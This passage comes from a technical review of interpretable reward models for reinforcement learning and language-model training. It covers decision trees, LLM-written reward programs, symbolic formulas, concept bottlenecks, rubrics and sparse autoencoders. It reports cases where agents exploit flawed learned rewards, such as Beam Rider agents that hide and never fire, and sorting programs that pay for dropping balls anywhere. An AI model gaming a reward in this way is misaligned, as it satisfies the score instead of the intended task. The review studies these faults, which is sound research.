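| Breakout, balanced splits | 29.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |
| Beam Rider, balanced splits | 30.2 | 7.6 | 254.9 |

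The Atari scores are averages of the middle half of the runs, because a few lucky runs distort the plain average. "Balanced splits" refers to a penalty that made every split use both branches, which the researchers added after finding leaves that no frame could reach. Hardening lowered scores little on the simple tasks but by up to three quarters on Atari, although it helped slightly in one version of Breakout. Kalra and Brown suspect that a hardened reward changes too rarely to guide an agent through a complicated game. On the averages in the table, the network outscored the trees on both games, however the researchers used the trees.

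The CartPole tree shows that reading a learned reward can reveal a fault before any agent is trained on it. The true reward required the cart to stay on the track and the pole to stay upright, but in the random recordings the pole nearly always fell first. Nearly all the tree's decisions depended on the pole's angle, and no split captured the edge of the track. An agent trained on the tree still performed perfectly from the usual start, so its behaviour there did not reveal the fault. When Kalra and Brown started the cart at the edge, agents trained on the tree or on the network scored under 21 on average, compared with 172 for an agent trained on the true reward. However, the researchers already knew that position mattered, and someone who didn't might not notice the missing split.

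For the video games, Kalra and Brown interpreted each split by looking at the frames it sent most confidently to either side. In Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with many bricks missing, but they found no sign that it detected the ball hitting a brick, which is what scores points. In Beam Rider, one split rewarded frames in which a shot was about to hit an enemy ship and gave nothing to frames in which it had just hit. A yellow flash appears both when an enemy is destroyed and when a life is lost, and the tree had apparently associated the flash with losing a life. Agents trained on either the trees or the network often hid at the side of the screen and never fired. The flash explanation fits this behaviour, but the frames at the two ends of a split differ in many ways, and the researchers didn't test the explanation by removing the flash.

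### Rewards that a language model writes

A program can do more than a tree because it can count, store values and call other functions. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021) started with a sketch, a program with gaps, and filled the gaps using expert demonstrations. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022) also learned from expert demonstrations. A reward machine tracks which stage a task has reached, so it can, for example, reward filling a cup first and then delivering it.

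Language models made it possible to write the whole program automatically. In 2023, Eureka generated reward code from a description of the task and revised it based on the performance of agents trained with it. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes Eureka's rewards as effective but lacking interpretability and reusable parts. Eureka also needs the true reward to measure performance, so it doesn't help when the goal is to learn the true reward.

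GRACE, which Sapora and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in January 2026, learns rewards from demonstrations alone. A language model first reads recordings of an expert and writes candidate reward programs in Python. An evolutionary search then improves them. In each round, the algorithm shows the language model the code of some of the better programs, along with states that they score wrongly. The language model rewrites the code, and the algorithm keeps the best programs. If necessary, it then trains an agent on the best one, adds the agent's behaviour to the bad examples and searches again. This last step exposes programs that give an agent high reward even when it doesn't behave like the expert.

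The measure of a program's quality, its fitness, comes from AIRL:

fitness(r) = average over expert states of log D + average over other states of log(1 − D)

where D is AIRL's classifier with the program's reward r in place of f.

Sapora and colleagues say they chose this measure so that the rewards would transfer, but their version omits h, the part of AIRL that absorbs shaping. They also told the language model to write shaping into the program when a correct reward gave an agent too little guidance. Fu and colleagues' proof therefore doesn't cover GRACE.

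On four simulated walking tasks from MuJoCo, a standard physics benchmark, agents trained on GRACE's programs did about as well as those trained with opaque methods. GAIL, like AIRL, trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's.

| Task | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 2056 | 2028 |
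| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 1982 | 2108 |
| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 5521 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 6521 | 6512 |

A smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote equally good programs, so the method doesn't depend on one company's language model. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the language model. GRACE did worst relative to the networks on Humanoid, which has the most state variables. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model handled long lists of numbers poorly.

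The clearest gains came in BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight demonstrations per task, agents trained on a single GRACE program for many tasks reached 92% success. Agents trained on the true reward reached 95%, and GAIL reached 31% with 2,000 demonstrations per task. On a few tasks, GRACE's agents beat those trained on the true reward, because GRACE's programs also rewarded progress, while the true reward came only at the end.

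GRACE's programs eventually scored every held-out expert state above the bad examples in all the BabyAI tasks. But on a new task, opening the door that matches a key, the agent succeeded only 35% of the time, compared with 79% with the true reward. In a task with two doors, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the required order. In a task about sorting balls into rooms, some programs rewarded the agent for picking the balls up and dropping them anywhere. According to Sapora and colleagues, adding a suitable bad example fixes such errors, but someone has to find that example first. A person reading the two-door program could find one quickly, because the program has no line about the order of the doors.

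GRACE also learned rewards for three tasks in a phone's clock app, using 8 to 12 human recordings of each. Sapora and colleagues ran the tasks in AndroidWorld, a test environment for phone-using agents, and report the results as one training curve averaged over the tasks. The program for setting a timer gives 0.2 for opening the right tab, up to 0.7 more for typing the right digits in order, and 100 once all the digits match, even if the timer isn't running. It defaults to one minute if it can't find a time in the instruction. A user can read these rules in the code and change any she doesn't want.

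### Reused functions are weak evidence of transfer

Sapora and colleagues present the reuse of functions as a major advantage of code. In the BabyAI run with many tasks, the language model wrote many new functions at first, but after the tenth round it wrote far fewer and mostly reused existing ones. A function that summarises a set of goals became heavily used after the thirtieth round, when the language model reorganised the code. Reuse helps readers because they can understand a function once and recognise it wherever it appears.

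It provides little evidence of transfer, though. The functions moved between versions of one program, for tasks that already had demonstrations in that run, and the held-out data were new recordings of the same tasks. Even the three tasks that the researchers invented to make sure the language model hadn't seen them online came with demonstrations. Testing transfer would require freezing the program and applying it to a new instruction or kind of object. GRACE's program for "the red ball" looks objects up in a list of names and colours, so it should handle a blue box if "blue" and "box" are both on the list, but it would fail on an object missing from the list.

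### Formulas with a dozen terms

A formula can be shorter than a tree or a program. *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used symbolic regression, a search over possible formulas, to find rewards built from arithmetic and logical operators. The agents searched for rewards that would help them learn a given task, so the formulas did not have to reflect what a person wanted.

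*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns reward formulas from expert recordings. The candidate features are the state variables and all products of two or three of them, which gives 1,139 candidates for a robot with 17 state variables. The method chooses among them without knowing the true reward by using maximum-entropy IRL's assumption that experts are more likely to produce behavior with higher reward. It estimates the probability of each recording from the others, then keeps the features whose totals over each recording best track that probability. Maximum-entropy IRL then sets the features' weights.

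| Task | Terms in formula | Agent with formula | Agent with AIRL reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 5514 | 5264 | 6806 |
| Walker2d | 16 | 3108 | 1856 | 4242 |
| Hopper | 10 | 2110 | 1289 | 2901 |
| Ant | 20 | 2236 | −1189 | 1970 |

The AIRL networks had 609 parameters each. The formulas clearly lose little by being so short, but their lead over AIRL is less certain. AIRL scored −1189 on Ant here and 4308 in Sapora and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used a different simulator, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that AIRL could have done much better.

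On HalfCheetah, a running robot, totals from the learned formula had a correlation of 0.78 with the true reward. This is the formula:

R = (1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁)s₈ + (0.31s₁ − 0.38s₂ − 0.83s₀s₂)s₆ − 1.24s₉² + 1.03s₁₀²s₅ + 0.57s₁s₃

The variable s₈ is forward speed, so its large positive weight makes sense for a robot that should run. Baimukashev and colleagues also tested whether changing the formula would change the robot's behavior. Doubling the weight on s₈ raised the average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving the weight lowered the average to 0.09. Speeds varied a lot within each condition, but the averages moved in the expected direction. Few studies of readable rewards edit one term and check the predicted effect.

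The rest of the formula shows that people may misjudge what a formula does even when they can read every symbol. The researchers interpret the negative weight on s₂ as a penalty that matches the true reward's penalty for effort. But s₂ appears only in products with s₆. The method rescales every variable to an average of zero, so s₆ is often negative, and the term −0.38s₂s₆ then rewards a positive s₂.

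Baimukashev and colleagues expect their rewards to still work when the dynamics change, because the rewards depend only on the state, but they didn't test this. The selection method also has a weakness, because it treats whatever the expert does often as valuable. If the person demonstrating for the coffee robot always happened to hold her elbow high, elbow height could end up in the formula.

### How small a reward can be before it fails

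People can read a reward only if it is small, but a small reward may leave out something that matters. Pruning controls this trade-off explicitly through α, the penalty for each leaf. In the flight simulator, trees with about 20 leaves lost between 4% and 12% of the attainable improvement. Bewley and colleagues noticed that the gap between trees and neural networks seemed smaller when the true reward was more complicated, but they had only three tasks and say that the idea needs further tests.

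A reward can become too large to read easily while it still works well, as the digit gridworlds show. With digits from 0 to 3, three splits were enough, and Kalra and Brown could show which pen strokes each split responded to. With digits from 0 to 9, they used 15 splits. The hardened tree still reached 92.9% of the best possible return, but they found it hard to say how it sorted the digits. GRACE's program for setting a timer is about 220 lines long. A programmer can check it in a few minutes, but most phone users can't check it at all.

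Using a smaller reward model can sometimes improve the reward. Bewley and colleagues justify pruning partly by citing Tien and colleagues' finding that reward models with more capacity are more prone to causal confusion. A small model can fit fewer accidental patterns, though the car's small tree still penalised leaving the corridor.

A reward written in a readable form is also no clearer than its inputs. The coffee tree makes sense because "laptop distance" and "tilt" do. The Hopper program printed in the GRACE paper has only about 20 lines of simple arithmetic, but its inputs are called state[0], state[1] and so on. Its comments give values typical of the expert but don't explain what the variables measure. One comment describes a "strong bonus" for negative values of state[0], but the code doubles any negative value and adds it to the reward, so a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2, and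 a later line subtracts another 0.5. The comment has the sign wrong, just as the name "distance" can be wrong about a feature's direction.

The tree papers, published in 2022 and 2023, compared trees with small neural networks. Since then, language models have made programs much easier to produce, and opaque reward models such as Robometer have become far larger. None of the studies of trees, programs or formulas described here compares them with a general-purpose reward model of that size.

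Sapora and colleagues admit that code is poorly suited to images, sound and other raw input. Their example is rewarding a robot for going to the cat, which is difficult because nobody can write down in Python what a cat looks like. They suggest that the program could call a trained object detector or contain a small neural network for the part that is hard to code. For the coffee robot, such a program might use a detector to locate the laptop and then apply the 30 cm rule. The user could read and change the rule, but she could not tell from the code whether the detector had mistaken a black notebook for the laptop.

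## Scoring answers through named concepts

Helpfulness is hard to define in code, so chatbot developers usually compute rewards with a neural network that takes the answer as input. Researchers can make such a reward partly interpretable by having the network score the answer on named concepts, such as correctness, and then computing the reward from those scores.

### Reward models for language models

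A reward model for a language model reads a prompt and a complete answer, and outputs one number. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build one. Researchers give an existing language model a new output layer that produces a score, then use the Bradley–Terry formula to train the model on people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers use the finished reward model to train a chatbot towards high-scoring answers, or to pick the best of several answers the chatbot has written.

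A reward model's single score doesn't show which qualities earned it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of reward models that favour long answers whatever their quality, which makes chatbots wordy. A developer who could see that 60% of a high score came from length and 40% from helpfulness would know to correct the preference for length.

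A concept bottleneck is meant to make this visible. One part of the model reads the answer and scores it on named concepts. A second part computes the reward and receives only those scores, so anything that affects the reward has to pass through a concept. In this invented example, a person checks the answer and finds that it is mostly right, so she raises its correctness score from 0.4 to 0.9:

| Concept | Weight | Model's score | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
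|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correctness | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Verbosity | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Reward | | | 1.15 | 2.15 |

The Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers this answer to a rival with a reward of 1.6 rises from 39% to 63%. With an opaque reward model, she could have objected only to the total reward.

### Choosing which concept labels to buy

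*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model of this kind with ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. A second small network sets the weight of each concept based on the prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about medicines than in one about poetry.

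The concept scores need training labels of their own, which state which of two answers is more correct, more readable and so on. Ten such labels for every pair would be expensive, so the method buys them in batches and picks those with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the averages run over different versions of the model that the data so far allow. Suppose one version gives a 90% probability that answer A is more correct and another gives 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each version's own entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the label is worth about 0.53 bits. If both versions say 50%, the gain is zero. They agree that the case is a toss-up, and the label would not help to choose between them. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which could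 never give a positive number and is presumably a slip.)

Laguna and colleagues compared this rule with three others on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. Expected information gain improved concept accuracy fastest. A rule that combined uncertainty with a concept's influence on the reward came second, and picking the most uncertain labels did not help much. Accuracy at predicting the preferred answer was about the same under every rule. The paper shows these results as curves over five random seeds.

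All the baselines were other ways of choosing labels for the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance the bottleneck loses compared with an opaque reward model. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the researchers generated the preference labels from a weighted sum of the ten concepts. The list of concepts was therefore complete by construction, whereas it might not cover everything that affects real people's preferences. The test answers also came from the same collection as the training answers, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to new kinds of task.

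### Two earlier models with named attributes

Go and colleagues had already built a reward from named features in 2023 without any concept labels. They prompted a language model to score each answer on 13 features, including factuality, readability and repetitiveness, and used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted people's choices. To test the result, they generated 16 answers to a prompt, let each reward model pick one, and asked another language model, Claude 2, whether it preferred the pick to a random answer from the same 16:

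| Reward model | Win rate, assistant dialogues | Win rate, forum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Named features scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Named features scored by Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard reward model built on Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The second and third rows use the same underlying model, so the gain on dialogues probably comes from the named features. On forum questions, the difference between those two rows is within the margin of error.

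The small number of weights also made the reward more stable. Go and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and used one of each pair to pick the best of up to 256 answers. With named features, the other model gave the picks similar scores, but the scores from two standard reward models diverged as the number of candidates grew. This suggests that the standard models had fitted chance patterns in their training sample. In another test, which used a reward model trained on more data to stand in for the true preference, the models with named features overestimated the quality of their picks less. Go and colleagues also claim better generalisation, but they used familiar kinds of prompt and measured how closely their models matched reward models trained on larger datasets, so the result doesn't show transfer to new tasks.

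The weights are less informative than they look. With GPT-3.5, the largest weight went to "helpfulness", which is nearly the question people had answered when they chose. With Flan-T5, it went to "fail-to-consider-context", at +0.42, which would suggest that people liked answers that ignore the context. But in the paper's GPT-3.5 examples, good answers score high on this feature and bad ones score low, so a high score evidently means that the answer does consider the context. The robot feature called "distance" was misnamed in the same way, since it rose as the arm came closer.

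Wang and colleagues' ArmoRM, from 2024, uses 19 attributes from eight sets of human and machine ratings. It lets the weights depend on the prompt, and Laguna and colleagues later kept this idea. Its weights cannot be negative and add up to 1, so it could not subtract verbosity as the invented example does. Most of the attributes rose with length, so Wang and colleagues corrected each one separately:

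R = Σᵢ gᵢ(prompt) · (rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity)

Here rᵢ is the score on attribute i and gᵢ is its weight for this prompt. The researchers set each λᵢ so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity across a reference collection.

On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The standard reward model it started from scored 83.6, and a reward model about forty times its size scored 89.3. ArmoRM also learned from several extra datasets, so the named attributes may not explain all of the improvement. Opaque models have since overtaken it. On the harder RewardBench 2, it scores 66.5%, compared with 86.5% for a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, an opaque reward model of the same size.

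Laguna and colleagues criticise ArmoRM for including near-duplicate attributes (helpfulness appears twice, from different sources) and for never testing whether the attribute scores were accurate. Its weights also need careful interpretation because they depend only on the prompt. *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026) makes a related point about reward models that divide prompts among specialised subnetworks. Describing each subnetwork by the prompts it receives identifies topics, such as maths or finance, but does not explain why one answer is better than another.

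### Rubrics as rewards

A teacher marking an exam doesn't use the same ten concepts for every question. She writes a rubric, a checklist for that question. Since 2025, many researchers have used rubrics as rewards, especially for tasks where no program can check the answer, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) collects examples. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and a second language model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets them:

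reward = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ ÷ Σⱼ wⱼ

The verdict cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. Suppose an answer applies the formula and the patient's data correctly but recommends all 780 units without a warning. It meets one essential and one important criterion and scores 1.7 ÷ 5.3, or 0.32.

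This assumes that the pitfall describes what a good answer does, as Gunjal and colleagues say their pitfalls do. But the pitfall printed with this example describes the mistake, beginning "Does not mention the risks". Taken literally, with a weight of 0.9, it would reward the dangerous answer for leaving out the warning and raise its score to 0.49. In one of the paper's tests, removing all the pitfalls made no difference to the trained model's performance. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because language models are bad at anticipating serious mistakes, but reversed wording could have contributed.

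They used the rewards to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. These are the scores on 1,000 held-out conversations:

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| Overall impression, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
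| Rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which may favour models trained that way. But in a separate experiment, rubric training improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% relative to training on overall impressions. This shows that the benefit transfers to a new format, but doesn't test whether it transfers to new subjects, because the researchers chose training prompts to match GPQA's categories.

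In the rubric rows of the table, the judge read the rubric and gave the answer one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better than adding up the verdicts with fixed weights. However, the judge could take anything in the answer into account, even if the rubric didn't mention it, so there was no bottleneck. A reader of the rubric would know what the judge had been asked to consider but could not recompute the reward.

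*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the separate verdict on each criterion but replaces their sum with an estimate of the answer's underlying quality. Adding up fixed points can give very different patterns of verdicts the same total, and it ignores how well each criterion separates the answers being compared. The method borrows a model from exam design, in which the chance of meeting a criterion depends on the answer's quality, the criterion's difficulty and how sharply the criterion distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The reward is the quality that best explains the pattern of verdicts. Across four sets of tasks, the method scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

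### Deriving a rubric from people's choices

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, derive one general rubric from recorded preferences. A rubric that a language model invents without such data may list things people don't care about. For each pair of answers, a language model proposes criteria that would explain the recorded choice. A judge then applies them to the pair without being told which answer was preferred. If the judge picks the rejected answer, the language model revises the criteria and tries again.

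This produces many overlapping criteria. To thin them out, the algorithm turns each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning, then repeatedly adds the one that most increases the coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

E holds the vectors of the n chosen criteria, I is the identity matrix and ε sets the precision. With ε = 1, the determinant is 2 for two criteria with identical meanings and 2.25 for two unrelated ones, so the formula favours varied criteria. The process stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, and a language model then grouped them under five headings. *CDRRM* (2026) uses a similar check, keeping a rubric only if a judge using it makes the same choice as the human. *C2* (2026) trains a reward model to tell helpful rubrics from misleading ones.

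Xie and colleagues gave their rubric to several judges without training them further. These are accuracies on RewardBench 2:

| Judge | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.6% | 82.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.7% | 86.9% |

The paper emphasises that Qwen3-8B with the rubric beat the 78.2% scored by a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 trained on 26 million pairs. This comparison overstates the rubric's benefit, because Qwen3-8B had also been trained on an enormous amount of text, and another version of Skywork scored 86.5%. The rubric barely improved the strongest judge's score, perhaps because that judge already applied most of these criteria unprompted.

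In the same study, Xie and colleagues also tested the rubric on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, which includes kinds of task absent from the 70 pairs drawn from general conversation. The rubric raised accuracy by 6.6 points for chat, 2.6 for maths and 2.1 for code. For safety, it added 2.0 points on prompts that a chatbot should refuse and hardly changed the result on those it should answer. The rubric was therefore still useful outside chat, but the gains were much smaller. Because the judge already knew maths and programming, these gains don't show that the criteria alone would be enough to judge a proof. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that specialised fields may need their own rubrics.

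Researchers have since applied rubrics to more than text answers. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) derives them for multimodal generation, and *RUBAS* (2026) uses them to score everything an AI agent does during a task, to improve safety.

### When a concept score carries something else

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's score contains information about something other than that concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the team helps predict whether the person is male.

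Continuous scores make this easy. Suppose the model in the invented example learned to add 0.05 to correctness whenever an answer contains bullet points, because people in the training data tended to prefer such answers. The score for the partly wrong answer rises from 0.40 to 0.45. Both scores count as "incorrect" under a 0.5 cutoff, so measured concept accuracy stays the same. But correctness has a weight of 2, so the reward rises by 0.1, which can decide between two answers with similar rewards. The developer sees this increase as a reward for correctness, although it comes from the bullet points.

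*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the final label, as here, from leakage about other concepts. In the first kind, a predicted concept Ĉ contains more information about the label Y than the true concept C does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Researchers can measure this gap, as *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) did so for four designs of image classifier, with one training run each:

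| Design | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| A list of numbers for each concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concepts | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based design has a nearly perfect leakage score because it predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore useful only if the prediction also depends on the concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests this by changing the concept scores by hand. If correcting or corrupting them barely changes the prediction, the model is getting its information elsewhere.

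The most direct remedy is to make concepts binary, as in the "hard" bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the example, 0.40 and 0.45 would both become 0, and the bullet points would add nothing to the reward. But an answer with one slip may then score the same as one that is wrong throughout. Scores near the threshold are also still at risk, since a rise from 0.48 to 0.53 would now add 2 to the reward. Designers give each concept a list of numbers to recover lost accuracy, but the same paper warns that this tends to increase leakage, and the measurements in the table support this.

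Rubrics with yes-or-no verdicts are hard bottlenecks if a formula combines the verdicts. But a judge can still let one quality influence its verdict on another, as when a fluent essay gets high marks for its evidence. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly language models' marks for separate essay traits correlated after allowing for other causes. The average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 between judges, though the paper warns that such figures depend heavily on the method of calculation. A common precaution, used in the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), is to show the judge one criterion at a time. The judge still reads the essay, however, so fluent prose can still influence its verdict on the evidence.

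Laguna and colleagues mention leakage as a risk but don't measure it in their reward model. They found a related problem in the network that supplies its input. When they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3, which had probably been trained on UltraFeedback, extra concept labels hardly helped because the network's internal activity already tracked the concepts closely. Testing how fast a model learns concepts reveals little if its earlier training already covered them.

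### When the labels are wrong

Errors in training labels can also make a model's concepts unreliable. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, found that mislabelled concepts cut performance by up to 25% in image classifiers for birds, animals and faces. Their remedy assumes only that a label is better than the model's own guess, not that it is correct. During training, the model samples a guess for each concept from its current probabilities and learns from the label only when the guess and label differ.

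If the model gives the label a probability of p, standard training pulls it towards the label with a strength of 1 − p, and the new method with an average strength of (1 − p)². At p = 0.7, the pull falls from 0.3 to 0.09. The new method therefore pushes the model less towards certainty about a label that may be wrong.

On the bird images, the new method raised accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0% even without added errors. Penaloza and colleagues then flipped labels at random, more often where the original annotators had been unsure. The new method still reached 79.3%, compared with 73.3% for the standard one. Correcting concepts by hand also remained effective unless the error rate was very high. On the faces, however, the new method identified concepts slightly less well with the original labels.

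It is unclear how much this would help a reward model. The experiments assumed that the final labels were always right, but people's choices between answers are noisy too. The errors from flipped labels also tend to cancel out over many examples. If GPT-4o supplies the labels and consistently overrates the correctness of fluent answers, the errors all go in the same direction, and a model trained to follow those labels less closely would still learn the bias.

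Asking several judges might not expose such a bias. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels made language-model judges agree more with one another but not with people. If the judges share a misunderstanding, their agreement is not evidence that the concept matches its name.

### Whether a fixed list can cover new tasks

Gunjal and colleagues tried applying the same list of criteria, such as conciseness and correct information, to every prompt. This list did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, and they suggest the reason is that it missed what a particular question requires and the common mistakes in answering it. ArmoRM adjusts the weights of its 19 attributes by context, but this can't add a criterion the attributes don't cover, such as whether an answer gives a safe dose of bicarbonate.

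A broad concept such as "correctness" arguably covers the dose and applies to almost any other task, and Xie and colleagues' results in maths and code partly support this. But it transfers because the judge interprets it separately in each case, so a developer who reads "correctness: 0.4" for the bicarbonate answer can't tell whether the arithmetic or the dose lowered the score. A specific concept such as "recommends about 150 units in the first four hours" would show her that the score concerns the dose, but it would be useless for the next patient.

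Writing a new rubric for each prompt avoids this choice, but then only the procedure for writing criteria carries over to a new task, and each new set of criteria needs checking. The procedure also worked best with a reference answer. Without one, the HealthBench score fell from 35.9% to 32.0%, and reference answers are likely to be scarcest for tasks nobody has done before.

All these methods also depend on a person or language model to supply the right concepts. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) argues that labeling many attributes is expensive and that each attribute's score remains opaque. It instead looks for features that the reward model has already learned without labels.

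## Finding readable features inside a reward model

At the end of an answer, each layer of a language model holds several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. These numbers carry information about many qualities of the answer, including some that nobody has listed. People can rarely interpret the numbers directly, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned list.

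Someone has to work out what each SAE feature means after the SAE has learned it, whereas the concepts in a bottleneck are chosen in advance. The SAE's features may therefore not include the concepts a developer cares about.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A common version, the TopK SAE, processes a hidden state x in three steps:

1. Encoding. The network subtracts a learned offset b from x and multiplies the result by a matrix, W(enc). This gives one value for every feature on the list.
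2. Selection. The network keeps the k largest values, called activations, and sets the rest to zero.
3. Reconstruction. Each feature has its own direction, a list of numbers as long as x. The network multiplies the direction of each active feature by its activation, adds up the results and adds b back.

In symbols, with z for the activations and x̂ for the reconstruction:

z = TopK(W(enc)(x − b))

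x̂ = W(dec)z + b

Training minimises the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖². If the hidden state is (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and the reconstruction is (1.9, 1.2, 0.5), the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.05. Some SAEs replace the fixed k with a penalty on the total activity, or with a learned threshold for each feature.

Limiting the number of active features means the network reconstructs the hidden state best if each feature stands for a pattern that often recurs. Without this limit, a network with more features than there are numbers in x could copy the hidden state perfectly without learning any such patterns. Researchers hope a person would recognise these patterns, but the loss measures only reconstruction, so it can't guarantee this.

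To label a feature, researchers run the model on many texts and collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly. They give these passages to another language model, which writes a short description of the feature. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and rated from 1 to 5 how consistent each pattern was. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used a stricter check in an early study of small language models trained on a reward. They asked GPT-4 to predict a feature's activations from its description alone, then correlated the predictions with the real activations.

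Their study also shows how the choice of texts can distort the labels. They rewarded a small model for continuing film reviews in a positive tone, then had GPT-4 describe 50 of its features. Twenty-one of the descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, but so did 13 of 50 for the model before this training. Marks and colleagues thought it very unlikely that so many of a general model's features would be specific to films. They had collected the activating passages from film reviews, where a feature for negative opinions of any kind can't be distinguished from one for negative film reviews. Someone reading the label would wrongly conclude that the feature was useless for restaurant reviews.

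### From active features to an itemised score

A linear reward head computes the same kind of weighted sum as the coffee robot's reward, with the activations as feature values. Inactive features have an activation of zero and drop out, which leaves a short itemised score. In this invented example, three features are active:

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 2.0 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
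| Length | 3.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Apologises | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Reward | | | 1.2 |

Length supplies 0.6 of the 1.8 positive points, or a third. Without it, the total reward would fall by half, and the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers this answer to a rival with a reward of 0.9 would fall from 57% to 43%. A developer who does not want to reward length can set the feature's weight to zero, which leaves the reward unchanged for answers in which the length feature is inactive.

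Real itemised scores are much longer. In one model described below, the SAE turns 3,072 numbers into 49,152 features, of which up to 144 are active at once. A developer would presumably look only at the largest contributions, although many small ones can add up to more than a few large ones.

### A reward model built on sparse features

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* introduces SARM, a reward model built on a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researchers trained the SAE on about 50 million passages of web text, using hidden states from halfway up a Llama 3 model. They took only the hidden state at the end of each sentence, because a reward model has to judge whole answers rather than single words. They then removed the layers above the SAE and attached a linear reward head to its features. They trained the head and the remaining lower layers on a standard set of about 80,000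 preference pairs, keeping the SAE's encoder fixed.

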